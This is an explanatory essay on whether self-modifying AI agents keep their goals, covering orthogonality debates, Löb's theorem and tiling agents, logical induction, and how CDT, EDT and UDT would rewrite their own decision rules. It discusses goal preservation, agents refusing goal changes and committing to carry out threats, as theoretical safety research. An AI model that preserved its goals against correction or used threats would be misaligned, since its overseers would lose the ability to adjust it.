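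### Would a general intelligence question its goals?

Means-rationality might also be too narrow a picture of a very intelligent system. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) distinguish instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to given goals, from general intelligence of the human kind. In their view, the claim that superintelligent AI would escape human control relies on general intelligence, while the orthogonality thesis is true only of instrumental intelligence. Humans can reflect on their goals and revise them, sometimes on ethical grounds. Someone brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could come to see that goal as pointless. Müller and Cannon ask what would stop a system far more capable than humans from doing the same.

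Totschnig (2020) similarly argues in *Fully Autonomous AI* that a general AI may well modify its final goal as it develops its understanding of the world. Totschnig claims that such an AI is possible in principle, whether or not anyone could build one today.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligent AI could reflect on its final goals, and leaves open how often it would. But Häggström argues that the AI would judge alternative goals by its current one, so a paperclip maximiser that considers caring about ecosystems instead will usually decide against it. The AI can fully understand an ethical argument and still have no reason to act on it.

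The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip-maximising AI could not see that ecosystems matter more and switch goals. Häggström answered that if the AI switched, its goal had never been simply to maximise paperclips, but something like maximising them until a worthier goal turned up. This answer protects the claim that agents keep their final goals, but it makes the claim less useful for prediction, because people could watch an AI make paperclips for years without knowing whether its goal had that extra clause.

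Häggström admits that the answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible. They might not be if three contested philosophical claims were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that knowing them compels it to act on them. Häggström doubts this combination but does not rule it out. He also passes on an intermediate possibility suggested by Stuart Armstrong, in which an AI's goal shifts as the AI reflects and then settles at one of a limited number of stable points. Designers would then need to start the AI close to a good one.

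People do revise their goals, which partly supports Müller and Cannon. But Häggström suggests that they may do so because they don't know clearly what they want, in which case a more intelligent agent might revise its goals less. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) criticises the assumption that an intelligent agent has one overriding goal that determines all the others, and argues that obsession with a single goal would confine an agent to a very small niche. Having many aims doesn't by itself make an agent's values unstable, since a utility function can weigh thousands of them. But the argument for goal preservation requires a fixed standard for judging edits, which an agent without settled weights lacks.

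### Giving up a goal in order to achieve it

Changing a goal can serve it in cases beyond the exceptions that Omohundro and Bostrom list. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia wants only to push the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pushing the left button makes Sia want only to push the right one, and pushing the right one reverses the change. Sia can keep its original goal only by never pushing the left button, which would do nothing to achieve that goal. If Sia always pushes the button it currently prefers, it pushes the left one every other time.

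Häggström describes a paperclip maximiser captured by a more powerful AI whose goal is to preserve ecosystems. The captor demands that the paperclip maximiser adopt this goal, and can read its source code, so pretending won't work. If the paperclip maximiser refuses, the captor will destroy it and any paperclips the captor comes across. If it agrees, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, the size of Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise. Agreeing leads to more paperclips, so the paperclip maximiser rewrites its goal.

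This case creates a difficulty for Southan and colleagues. If the captive refuses, it still has its goal but has not taken the means necessary to achieve it, so it is irrational by their standard. Means-rationality could then require an agent to give up a goal when doing so helps achieve the goal, but could never require it to keep a goal for that reason, and it is hard to see what would justify this difference.

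An agent that foresaw such threats could add a final goal of never giving in to them and let possible captors read that goal, much as Omohundro's agent adds a desire for retribution to deter attackers. A captor that only wanted to change the agent's goal would then gain nothing by making the threat. Häggström notes that the captive gives in under either of the two classical decision theories, but apparently not under functional decision theory, a newer rule that its proponents designed partly to make agents immune to this kind of blackmail. If the captor carries out the threat anyway, an agent that refuses for either reason loses the paperclips that giving in would have saved.

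## Can an agent prove that its successor will share its goals?

An agent with every reason to keep its goals still has to find out whether its successor would keep them. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent can do this because, in their model, it can predict what its successor will do. But an agent can't predict all the actions of a successor smarter than itself, because if it could, it would already be as smart. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares called this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge, in a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2015), the agent has to reason about its successors abstractly instead.

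People already reason about machines this way. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know which moves it would make against Garry Kasparov, but they knew how it searched through possible games. LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* explains that this knowledge justified their belief that it was trying to win and was good at it.

Fallenstein and Soares argued that expected utility maximisation does not reflect the Vingean principle. Formal proof reflects it better, because a proof can cover every action a successor might take without specifying any of them. They doubted that real agents would ever act on proofs alone, but they considered proof the best formal model of abstract reasoning available at the time.

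### A parent that acts only on proof

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A parent agent can build a child that has the same goal G and reasons in the same formal system T, a set of axioms and rules strong enough for arithmetic. Each agent performs an action b only after proving in T that b leads to G, written b → G.

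Suppose G is that every book survives the year, and the parent is thinking of building a child to look after the books. Building the child is itself an action, so the parent must first prove that it leads to G. Write □A for "T proves A". The parent knows the child's program, and would like to argue as follows:

1. If I build the child, it will perform some action b.
2. The child performs b only if □(b → G).
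3. Therefore b → G.
4. Therefore G.

The third step goes from "the child proved it" to "it is true". To take that step, the parent needs to know, for every action b, that

□(b → G) → (b → G).

LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes trust in this setting as the ability to prove that whatever a later agent concludes will be true. The parent seems justified in trusting the child this way, because it reasons in T itself and acts on its own theorems. It could check a finished proof from the child line by line, but it has to decide whether to build the child before the child has proved anything.

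### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a system like T can show that a proof of A would be correct only if it can already prove A. In symbols, with ⊢ for "proves":

if T ⊢ □A → A, then T ⊢ A.

Let A be the statement b → G. If T justified the trust the parent needs for every action, then by Löb's theorem T would also prove b → G for every action. The child's rule would then allow it to do anything. So the parent can trust the child in this way only if T is useless as a guide to action, a problem called the Löbian obstacle.

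Halbach (2026), in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, gives a short derivation that shows where the trouble comes from. Suppose T proves □A → A for every statement A. Gödel's method produces a statement γ that is equivalent to "T does not prove γ". T can then reason about γ:

1. If □γ, then γ is false, because γ denies □γ.
2. If □γ, then γ is true, because T takes whatever it proves to be true.
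3. So □γ is false.
4. That is what γ asserts, so γ is true, and T has now proved γ.
5. T can confirm that it has proved γ, so □γ is true, which contradicts step 3.

A system is inconsistent if it proves that every statement it can prove is true. Löb's theorem is stronger. If a system cannot prove a particular statement, it also cannot prove that the statement would be true if it were provable.

Agents that never write out formal proofs can run into the same difficulty. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) derives it from three common assumptions about belief: an agent believes what follows from its beliefs, believes that it has those beliefs, and believes every theorem of its logic. If the agent can also form sentences about its own beliefs, Löb's theorem applies to it. Several standard logics of knowledge and belief include these assumptions and become inconsistent for such agents.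 The paper proposes two replacements that avoid the problem.

### Trust that runs out

A parent can trust a child that uses a weaker formal system than its own. Call the original system T0, and let T1 be T0 plus axioms stating that everything T0 proves is true. A parent that uses T1 can then conclude that whatever a child using T0 proves is true. For that parent to be trusted in the same way, its own parent needs T2, which adds to T1 axioms stating that everything T1 proves is true, and so on.

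Each generation has to use a weaker system than the one before, so an agent that starts with T100 can have 100 generations of descendants. The last one, in T0, can't approve even an exact copy of itself. Starting with a higher number only postpones this. Logicians can extend the numbering beyond the finite numbers with ordinals, but any decreasing sequence of ordinals still ends after finitely many steps.

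An agent that requires this proof keeps its goals but gets stuck, because it can no longer approve a change that would clearly help, such as running the same program on a faster computer. Each generation of its descendants can also prove less than the one before. A designer who wants the system to keep improving will be tempted to drop the proof requirement, but that would also remove the guarantee that successors share the agent's goals.

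### Ways round the obstacle

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, considers a simple rule under which an agent may act on □A ("A is provable") whenever it may act on A. This works well for an agent with an assistant that only proves theorems, since the agent no longer has to recheck every proof. But if the agent proves "A or □A" without proving either one individually, the rule still forbids it to act, even though proving either would permit the action.

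Weaver's answer adds a predicate for "assertible", meaning that a statement has a perfect rational justification. The rules let the agent infer "A is assertible" (□A) from A, but not A from □A. The resulting system can prove that all its theorems are assertible. If the original system is sound, the new one never proves a false statement of arithmetic or proves that one is assertible. An agent that treats □A as permission to act can then act on "A or □A". However, this claim is weaker than A, and the agent has to give up the law that every statement is true or false when it reasons about assertibility.

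A successor that acts for itself is harder to approve than an assistant, because the original agent must vouch in advance for every judgement the successor might make. Weaver points out that the agent can avoid this problem by letting the successor think but not act. For a system that modifies itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* proposes that an agent should believe, outside its formal logic, that the logic is sound. It would then accept a proof from any other agent that used the same logic. But a reply objects that the old logic and the belief in it together form a new system, which doesn't establish its own soundness. The agent can trust others that use the old logic, as an agent with T1 can trust one with T0, but this doesn't let it trust agents that use the new system.

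### A number that nobody specifies

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe two endless chains of agents in which each agent can justify building the next and none falls below a fixed level of mathematical strength. One of these constructions, parametric polymorphism, gives every agent the same system, with an extra symbol κ that stands for some whole number that the axioms don't specify. Under another axiom, if κ is above 0 and the system proves a statement about κ, then the same statement is true of κ − 1.

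For example, suppose the agents' goal is that no book gets wet in the next κ days, the parent takes a day to build the child, and the parent can prove that the books will stay dry that day. The child will act only after proving that its action will keep them dry for the next κ days. The extra axiom lets the parent conclude that they will stay dry for κ − 1 days after the first day, and the day of building brings the total to κ. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. The parent can therefore approve the child, and the child can approve its own successor in the same way.

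The extra axiom is also safe to use. It makes no claim when κ is 0, so if the other axioms are true, every theorem is true for that value. If all the theorems are true for one value of κ, the extra axiom is true for the next value, and so are the theorems. Löb's theorem causes no problem because κ falls by one whenever the agent relies on its own proofs, and the agent never learns the starting value of κ.

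But the method works only for some goals. If the agents want somebody to carry the books upstairs eventually, the parent would have to prove that κ is above 0, which it can't do. Being strict about such goals makes sense because, in an endless chain, each agent could approve a child because the child would see to the books later, and nobody would ever carry them upstairs.

Weaver calls the two constructions clever but thinks they have "a nonstandard flavor", and doubts that the problem as posed has a standard solution. Weaver's own chain for agents that act is similar. An endless decreasing sequence of unspecified numbers sets how many times over the agent must prove the goal assertible.

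Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented a related method in real software, building a principle of the form "if A is provable, then A" in HOL4, a program that checks formal proofs. This required them to assume a large cardinal, an infinite set so big that the usual axioms of mathematics cannot prove it exists. To extend the principle to systems that replace themselves, they assumed an infinite hierarchy of such sets. In a document from the funder Open Philanthropy, an external reviewer noted that the paper did not apply the principle to any self-updating program and that the approach might fail at scale.

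Löb's theorem can produce trust instead of blocking it. In *A simple model of the Löbstacle*, each agent in a chain can quit, continue or explode. If a proof of some claim about the chain would make that claim true, then by Löb's theorem it has a proof. An agent can come to trust its successor this way, but only if it considers its options in a favourable order. Its trust fails if it has to consider exploding before it has correctly worked out what continuing would lead to. The post concludes that this is not a robust foundation.

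An agent that accepts only proven improvements will miss infinitely many real ones, even if it has solved the problem of trust. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) count a new program as an improvement if it outputs 1 on a certain input and the old program doesn't. The old program might fail by running forever, and watching it run can't establish that in general. A computer can list everything that a given system proves, but no computer can list all the true improvements, so infinitely many of them have no proof in that system.

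Moser and colleagues also show that no other automatic gate does better in every respect. For any gate that always reaches a decision, there is a candidate that runs the gate on itself, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it, so the gate must either accept a bad change or reject a good one. This is a worst case, but it limits what any designer can promise about a fully automatic check on unrestricted programs.

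### From proof to probability

Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem, which concerns proof, fails for probabilistic belief. Say that a system strongly believes a statement if it assigns the statement a probability of at least 99%. Under a probabilistic version of the theorem, any system that can prove "if I strongly believe A, then A" can also prove A. Let A be 0 = 1. A sensible system assigns this probability 0, and may well be able to prove that it does. If so, it can prove "if I strongly believe that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", because it can prove that the condition is false. But it can't prove that 0 = 1, so the probabilistic version is false.

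Löb's own argument breaks down when degrees of belief replace proofs, partly because doubts add up. A proof of A and a proof that A implies B together give a proof of B, but someone who is 99% sure of A and 99% sure that A implies B may be only 98% sure of B.

Before a system can trust its own probabilities, it needs a consistent way to assign probabilities to statements about them. Consider the sentence "the system gives this sentence a probability below 30%". A system that knew its own probabilities exactly could not assign one consistently, because if it chose 30% it would know the sentence was false, and if it chose 29% it would know the sentence was true. Paul Christiano and colleagues (2013) solved this by letting the system be slightly uncertain about its own probabilities. If the probability of a statement lies strictly between two numbers, the system is certain that it does, but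 it need not be certain of the exact figure. It gives the sentence above a probability of 30%, and assigns a 30% chance that the true figure is very slightly lower. Christiano and colleagues proved that a consistent assignment of this kind exists, but their proof gives no way to calculate one and does not show that an agent using such probabilities could approve its successor.

Jessica Taylor, Christiano and Fallenstein also developed reflective oracles, which let agents form probabilities about themselves and about other agents like them. Demski explains in *Seeking Collaborators* why this doesn't settle the question of trust. With a reflective oracle, a computation can foresee the output of any computation, including itself. An agent with such an oracle can foresee everything its successor will do, so it doesn't face the difficulty the Vingean principle describes. No known physical computer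 could work like this.

### Logical induction

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, is a more realistic account of a reasoner that hasn't finished thinking. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, such as a claim about a digit of pi that nobody has calculated, and revises them as it computes more. The probabilities are like prices in a market whose traders are all the betting strategies a computer could carry out efficiently. The method sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

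This gives the reasoner a modest kind of trust in itself. In the long run, its current estimate of a quantity comes to match what it expects its later, better informed estimate to be. It doesn't need to know the later estimate, which fits the Vingean principle.

Turning this into trust in a successor's choices has proved much harder. There is one limited tiling theorem for agents based on logical induction. Each day the agent takes one of two actions, and it can compare its own way of choosing with letting another program choose. The theorem assumes that the agent eventually values acting in its usual way as highly as its best particular action, even if another program has recently been choosing for it. Under that assumption, the agent eventually expects to gain nothing by handing its choices to the other program for a fixed number of days.

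The theorem compares the agent only with programs whose actions the agent could work out in advance. It therefore doesn't cover successors that are smarter than the agent or that react to what they observe, which are the successors the theory is about.

The fixed number of days also matters, because the agent gradually learns to trust itself for one day, then two, and so on, and longer periods can take longer to learn. If the period keeps growing, the agent may never trust itself for all of it. It may then decide against starting a plan that it is sure would work if continued, because it doubts that it would continue.

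A logical inductor makes good estimates about the actions it usually takes, but it may also badly misjudge actions it never takes, such as rewriting its own source code, because it gets no feedback on them. An agent could therefore refuse a good rewrite indefinitely without learning that it was wrong. The theorem also assumes that the agent's utility depends only on its actions, which excludes situations in which somebody predicts what the agent will do and responds to the prediction.

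### Is any of this relevant to neural networks?

Demski worked on tiling for years but has lost interest in approaching it through Löb's theorem. In a discussion of *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski says this is because probabilistic results look strong enough and have "much less suspicious-looking solutions", and because maximising expected value is a better model of how agents act. Demski would rather prove safety properties of a whole system, including that they persist through self-modification, than have the system prove that each action is safe. Demski has since sketched theorems of this kind for updateless agents, which choose what they would have wanted to commit to before learning their situation. Demski thinks Löb's theorem may still matter for explaining how agents cooperate.

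A more basic objection is that the theory doesn't describe the AI systems people build. A neural network has no list of axioms and no goal written as a formula, and it doesn't need a proof before it acts. Nobody could write out the statement b → G for a large language model, let alone prove it. Demski accepts that tiling results remain very theoretical and are a long way from offering practical advice that isn't already obvious. So far, the theorems don't help an engineer determine whether a trained model's successor will share its values.

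Defenders of proofs reply that a long series of changes requires extraordinary confidence in each one. If each change has a 99.9% chance of being harmless and the risks are independent, 1,000 changes have only a 37% chance of all being harmless. For a 90% chance of getting through a billion changes safely, the risk from each would have to be about one in ten billion. Developers of today's self-improving agents use testing instead of proofs, but it is hard to see how testing or informal judgement could provide that much confidence. A proof alone can't provide it either, because it rules out only mistakes in reasoning. If the axioms misdescribe the hardware, or the goal leaves out something people care about, the result can be bad even when every step of the proof is valid.

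Another participant in the discussion suggests keeping one level of the system fixed, such as the learning algorithm, while the rest becomes more powerful. The system would then never have to approve a change to everything at once, and it might be easier to argue that it will behave well. Demski replies that if nobody understands the algorithm, one can't rule out that training will produce agents inside the system with their own views about self-improvement. Fixing the learning algorithm doesn't prevent this, because what the system has learned can still change.

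A small, fixed proof checker avoids part of the difficulty, because it can check a proposed change without anyone having to understand the network that proposed it. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) argues that such systems are becoming practical. A language model proposes a change to a program together with a proof that the change respects certain rules, and the checker accepts or rejects it. The paper's example is a tower of interpreters, which are programs that run other programs. The user's program is at the bottom, and the program at each level can modify the interpreter directly above, which runs it. The rules allow only changes that extend the language without altering what existing programs do. One accepted change makes the expression (2 3 4), which applies the number 2 as if it were a function, return the product of the three numbers, 24. The checker rejects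 a change that would double every numerical result, because no proof exists that it leaves existing programs unchanged.

Amin's system can also modify its rules for accepting changes, but those modifications must pass a check one level up. The parent in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's problem has to vouch for all its child's future judgements at once, whereas Amin's system requires a new proof for each change. This works because programmers can define exactly what it means for a changed interpreter to preserve the behaviour of old programs. Nobody has a comparable definition of what it means for a language model to keep its values.

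## Which decision rules would choose to keep themselves?

An agent that fully trusts its successor to share its goals may still want that successor to use a different decision rule. The theorem of Everitt and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't cover cases in which someone predicts the agent's choices, for instance by reading its program, and acts on the prediction.

An agent is dynamically consistent if, on reaching a later decision, it prefers the action that it earlier wanted itself to take in that situation. Learning something new need not make it inconsistent. The book-loving agent can plan to carry the books upstairs if the forecast turns bad, and then do so. An inconsistent agent would like to tie its own hands, although its utility function hasn't changed, and the power to edit its decision rule gives it an easy way to do that. (Some philosophers also call an agent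 consistent if it foresees its later choice and plans around it. Such an agent never breaks a plan, but it may still wish it could bind itself.)

### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. In the version in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), the predictor has been right in 99% of previous cases.

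The two best-known decision rules disagree about this problem. Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an act by what it causes. Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an act by what it indicates, including things the act has no influence over. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, defines them in terms of the expected value E of utility U:

CDT: choose the act *a* with the highest E[ U if something outside the agent set the act to *a* ]

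EDT: choose the act *a* with the highest E[ U given that the agent does *a* ]

Sjölander's running example is a gene that makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Even if smoking were harmless, smokers would get more cancer than other people. That would be a reason not to smoke under this simple form of EDT, but not under CDT, because giving up smoking doesn't remove the gene.

In Newcomb's problem, CDT recommends taking both boxes. If p is the probability that the opaque box holds the million, taking only that box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. EDT recommends taking only the opaque box, because doing so is a strong sign that the million is there.

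### Why causal decision theory would replace itself

Now suppose that a CDT agent hears about the game a day early, before the predictor has examined it, and can rewrite its own decision rule. The predictor will examine whatever program it finds, so a rewrite can cause a different prediction. The agent compares two options:

- Commit to taking one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Stay as it is and take both: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

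An agent using CDT would therefore choose to stop using it for this game. With these prizes, the commitment raises the agent's expected winnings as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) reaches the same result without a predictor. Somebody is about to copy a CDT agent, which will then play a game against its copy. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Once the copy exists, neither agent's choice affects the other's, so both defect and get 1. But if the agent can rewrite itself before it is copied, the copy will inherit the change, so the agent makes itself cooperate and gets 2.

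If the agent's first chance to rewrite itself comes after the copying, it declines, because its edit can no longer causally affect the copy. It declines even though its preferences are the same as before and it knows that the copy will choose as it does.

### What the replacement still gets wrong

The same limit applies to the successor that a CDT agent would build. According to Arbital's online encyclopedia entry *Son of CDT*, this successor takes one box if the predictor examined the successor itself, but takes both boxes if the predictor examined the earlier CDT agent and predicted the successor's choice from that.

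Suppose the predictor scans the agent at noon and the agent rewrites itself at one o'clock. The rewrite can't change the scan, so the agent concludes that its successor should take the extra $1,000. A good predictor will have foreseen this at noon and left the opaque box empty. Any further agents that the successor builds will also treat scans made before the first rewrite as fixed, so the fault persists.

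Soares and Fallenstein show how someone could exploit this. A researcher has a copy of a wealthy agent's original source code and a virus that, once released, would cost each of them $150 million unless the agent paid $100 million to stop it. The researcher is cautious and will release the virus only if confident that the agent will pay. The agent can rewrite itself after the researcher gets the code but before the researcher decides. It would do well to make itself refuse to pay, because the researcher could predict this from the original code and would not release the virus.

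A CDT agent doesn't make the edit. It treats the researcher's prediction as outside its control, and once the virus is out, paying costs $50 million less than refusing. If it were sure the threat was coming, it would even pay up to $49 million to avoid an edit that made it refuse.

A CDT agent that improves itself therefore doesn't end up with a rule free of CDT's weaknesses. Yudkowsky notes that CDT's successor and a rival rule, updateless decision theory, both seem stable under self-modification, so developers can't rely on an AI to correct a bad decision rule the way it would correct a mistake about physics. In a reply, Paul Christiano suggests building a system that defers to human judgement about decision rules, much as it would have to defer about values. Developers then wouldn't need to find the right rule first.

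### Does replacing itself count against a rule?

*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) argues that the correct decision theory should endorse its own use. Otherwise, people might do worse by adopting the correct theory, and their loved ones might have reason to keep them from learning it.

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) defends CDT and notes that 57 years of debate have produced no consensus. Neal describes versions of the game that people could run today, in which the predictor uses statistical patterns to predict somewhat better than chance. Neal argues that taking both boxes is rational in such a game because a person's thoughts while deliberating cannot affect a box that is already full.

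CDT's advice to replace itself doesn't show that CDT is wrong. The agent that rewrites itself the day before the prediction is right that the rewrite will earn it the million, and a defender of CDT can say that it is sometimes rational to make oneself choose irrationally later. Sjölander complains that writers often claim one decision theory outperforms another without defining what it means to perform well. Here, a rule's payoff depends on whether one counts from before the prediction or after it. This dispute matters less for predicting what a self-modifying AI will do, because a CDT system that expects to meet predictors has a reason to adopt a different rule even if CDT is the correct account of rational choice.

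The agent can lose that reason to change its decision rule if it thinks it might be a simulation. Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the agent's thoughts, so the agent can't tell whether it is real or simulated. Suppose it assigns probability q to being the simulation and cares how much money the real agent gets. Taking one box then causes the real agent to gain $1,000,000 with probability q and costs it $1,000 otherwise, so CDT takes one box if q is more than about one in a thousand.

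In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) generalise this idea and prove that, under certain conditions, the policies CDT allows include the one that looks best before the game begins. An agent with such beliefs could keep CDT and lose nothing. But the idea is less natural for a predictor that works from statistics, because it runs no simulation that the agent could be in.

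### Evidential decision theory

EDT takes one box even after the predictor has filled them, so Newcomb's problem gives it no reason to change. But EDT does have a reason, as CDT does, in a variant where both boxes are transparent. Here the predictor puts $1 million in the second box only if it predicts that the agent will take just that box on seeing the money. An EDT agent that sees the $1 million is already certain it is there, whether or not it also takes the $1,000, so it takes both boxes. A reliable predictor foresees this, and the agent usually finds the second box empty. Before the prediction, an EDT agent would therefore want to change itself so that it would take only the second box.

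EDT can also lose money by paying for good news. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, an agent believes there is a 0.4% chance of a company scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts perfectly how the agent would respond to a message demanding $100 million. The researcher sends the message, which explains the whole scheme, only if either there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse.

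An EDT agent that gets the message pays. Given that it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, whereas if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. Paying does nothing to prevent a scandal, though. Before the researcher makes the prediction, the agent can compare the expected losses, in millions of dollars:

- Be an agent that pays: 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2
- Be an agent that refuses: 0.004 × 150 = 0.6

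By EDT's own reasoning, the agent should rewrite itself to refuse.

### Choosing as one would have wanted to commit

CDT and EDT both fail in another example, counterfactual mugging, which Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport use to introduce updateless decision theory. Omega, an imaginary being that predicts the agent perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. The agent knows all this, and the coin has landed heads.

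After the toss, paying seems to be a pure loss, so an agent using CDT or EDT refuses. Before the toss, however, being an agent that pays has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45, while being one that refuses has an expected value of zero. An agent using either rule would therefore want to commit to paying before the toss, but without a commitment it would refuse afterwards.

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent chooses what it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it is in. It evaluates its options using its prior, the probabilities it had before it saw anything, so it pays the $10 without having promised to. For the same reason, it can carry out a costly threat if being known to carry out such threats was worth the risk. A UDT agent could therefore deter attackers without adding a desire for retribution to its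 goals, as Omohundro's agent had to.

Evaluating whole plans in advance isn't enough. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent that did this but still reasoned causally would pay the researcher who holds its old source code. UDT therefore also treats the agent's choice as the output of a procedure that may run in several places, including inside somebody's prediction. Nobody had a fully satisfactory formal account of how to treat choices this way when Soares and Fallenstein wrote.

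Dai's first version, UDT 1.0, picks one response at a time. After observing *o*, it chooses the response to *o* that has the highest expected utility under its prior. This can go wrong when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks it to press a red or a green button, wipes its memory of the choice, and asks again, telling it that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks its other choice is more than two-thirds likely to be red, red looks better each time, so it may press red twice and get only $5. UDT 1.1 avoids this by comparing complete policies instead of single responses, so it presses green twice.

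### The theorem for complete policies

Demski proves that, under certain assumptions, neither version would strictly prefer to modify itself. In the model, a self-modifying action forces the agent to give particular responses to particular observations. For every such action, there is another that looks the same from outside but doesn't modify the agent. For example, a robot that can rewire itself with a soldering iron can also make the same movements without changing anything. Every policy that includes self-modification therefore has an effective policy, which produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification.

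The theorem for UDT 1.1 needs one assumption, Policy Fairness, which holds that a policy's expected utility depends only on its effective behaviour. The proof is short:

1. Take any policy that includes self-modification.
2. Its effective policy behaves in the same way without self-modification.
3. By Policy Fairness, the two are equally good.
4. The effective policy is also among the agent's options, so the self-modifying policy can't be better than all the policies without edits.

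For example, before Omega tosses the coin, a UDT 1.1 agent could rewire itself so that it has to pay on heads. But it could also just plan to pay, and both options are worth $45.

The theorem rules out only a strict preference for editing, so the agent might still make an edit that leaves the score unchanged. Demski also finds the result unsatisfying because the agent makes all its choices in one enormous calculation. That leaves no later decisions for it to trust, so the theorem avoids the problem the Vingean principle describes, in which an agent must rely on a successor whose actions it can't predict.

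### The theorem for one choice at a time

UDT 1.0 is a better test, since it makes each choice separately and may not know what its other choices will be. One way to prove the result is to assume that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each response in that policy also looks at least as good as the agent's own. Demski rejects this as too close to assuming that the agent's decisions are good. A second proof replaces it with five narrower assumptions:

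- **Limited Self-Modification.** Each edit fixes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and that response can't be a further edit.
- **Fine-Grained Fairness.** Making an edit is worth exactly as much as going through the same motions without it, given that the agent would respond in the way the edit dictates anyway.
- **Faith in Joint Argmax.** "Argmax" means the option that scores highest. The agent considers pairs made up of an action here and a response to the other observation. If it knows only that its other response will be the one from the best pair, it expects to do at least as well as if it could name that pair.
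- **Action Coordination.** The agent is certain that the response that looks best by itself is also the one from the best pair.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure.** The agent is certain that it chooses by UDT 1.0, although it may not know what it will choose.

The proof gives a sequence of values that starts with the value of an edit, and each is at least as large as the one before. In the table, "here" is the situation in which the agent could make the edit, and "there" is the situation in which the edit would take effect.

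| | Expected utility, by the prior, of | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| | making the edit here | |
| = | going through the motions here, with the edit's response there | Fine-Grained Fairness |
| ≤ | the best action here that isn't an edit, with the same response there | going through the motions is one such action |
| ≤ | the best pair of an action here that isn't an edit and any response there | the edit's response is one of those available |
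| ≤ | the best action here that isn't an edit, with the best pair's response there, whatever it is | Faith in Joint Argmax |
| = | the best action here that isn't an edit, with whatever response looks best by itself there | Action Coordination |
| = | the best action here that isn't an edit | Knowledge of Decision Procedure |

The edit is therefore worth no more than the best action that leaves the agent unchanged. The agent can conclude this without knowing which response it will give there, so the theorem is an advance on the one for UDT 1.1.

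The chain also shows where other rules fail. For a CDT agent awaiting Newcomb's predictor, the best pair includes taking one box, but taking both will look best later, when that choice is considered on its own. The agent therefore gains by forcing itself now to take one box. UDT 1.0 has the same problem with the red and green buttons, where an edit towards UDT 1.1 could earn it another $5.

### Why the problem has to be fair

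Both theorems assume some kind of fairness, as every theorem of this sort must. A decision problem is fair in this technical sense if its payoffs depend on what the agent does and not on how it thinks. For example, a fine for walking east is fair because any agent can walk another way, but a fine for being written in C++ rather than Python is unfair.

Without such an assumption, no decision rule could be guaranteed to keep itself. Somebody could offer a million dollars to any agent that deleted its copy of UDT, and a UDT agent that wanted money would delete it. A similar offer could lead an agent to delete any other rule. Newcomb's problem, by contrast, is fair because the predictor pays every agent it expects to take one box, however the agent reaches that choice.

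Fine-Grained Fairness requires more than the absence of such bribes. An early decision to force a later choice must also be worth exactly as much as the later choice itself. This condition may fail when the agent changes greatly in between. When a simple early system decides what its far more capable successor will do, it may reason much as other simple systems do, while the successor would reason more like other advanced systems. The two decisions would then be evidence about different agents' behaviour, so the early system might prefer to make the choice itself rather than leave it to its successor.

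### What the theorem asks of the agent

Demski describes the results as mathematical sketches and admits several weaknesses. The limits on self-modification are severe, whereas an agent that rewrites its own code would normally change its responses to a vast number of observations and could then rewrite itself again. Demski thinks a better theorem could allow much more than one changed response, but expects some limit to remain for agents that learn. Such an agent can't find out whether a permanent change was good, because it never reaches a time when all the consequences have been observed.

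Faith in Joint Argmax is also a very strong assumption. It requires the agent to estimate the value of its future choices as accurately as if it could already make them, which Demski calls almost a violation of the Vingean principle. This is like knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what the move is. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a preliminary web note from 2026, instead allows an error that averages out to zero as the agent learns.

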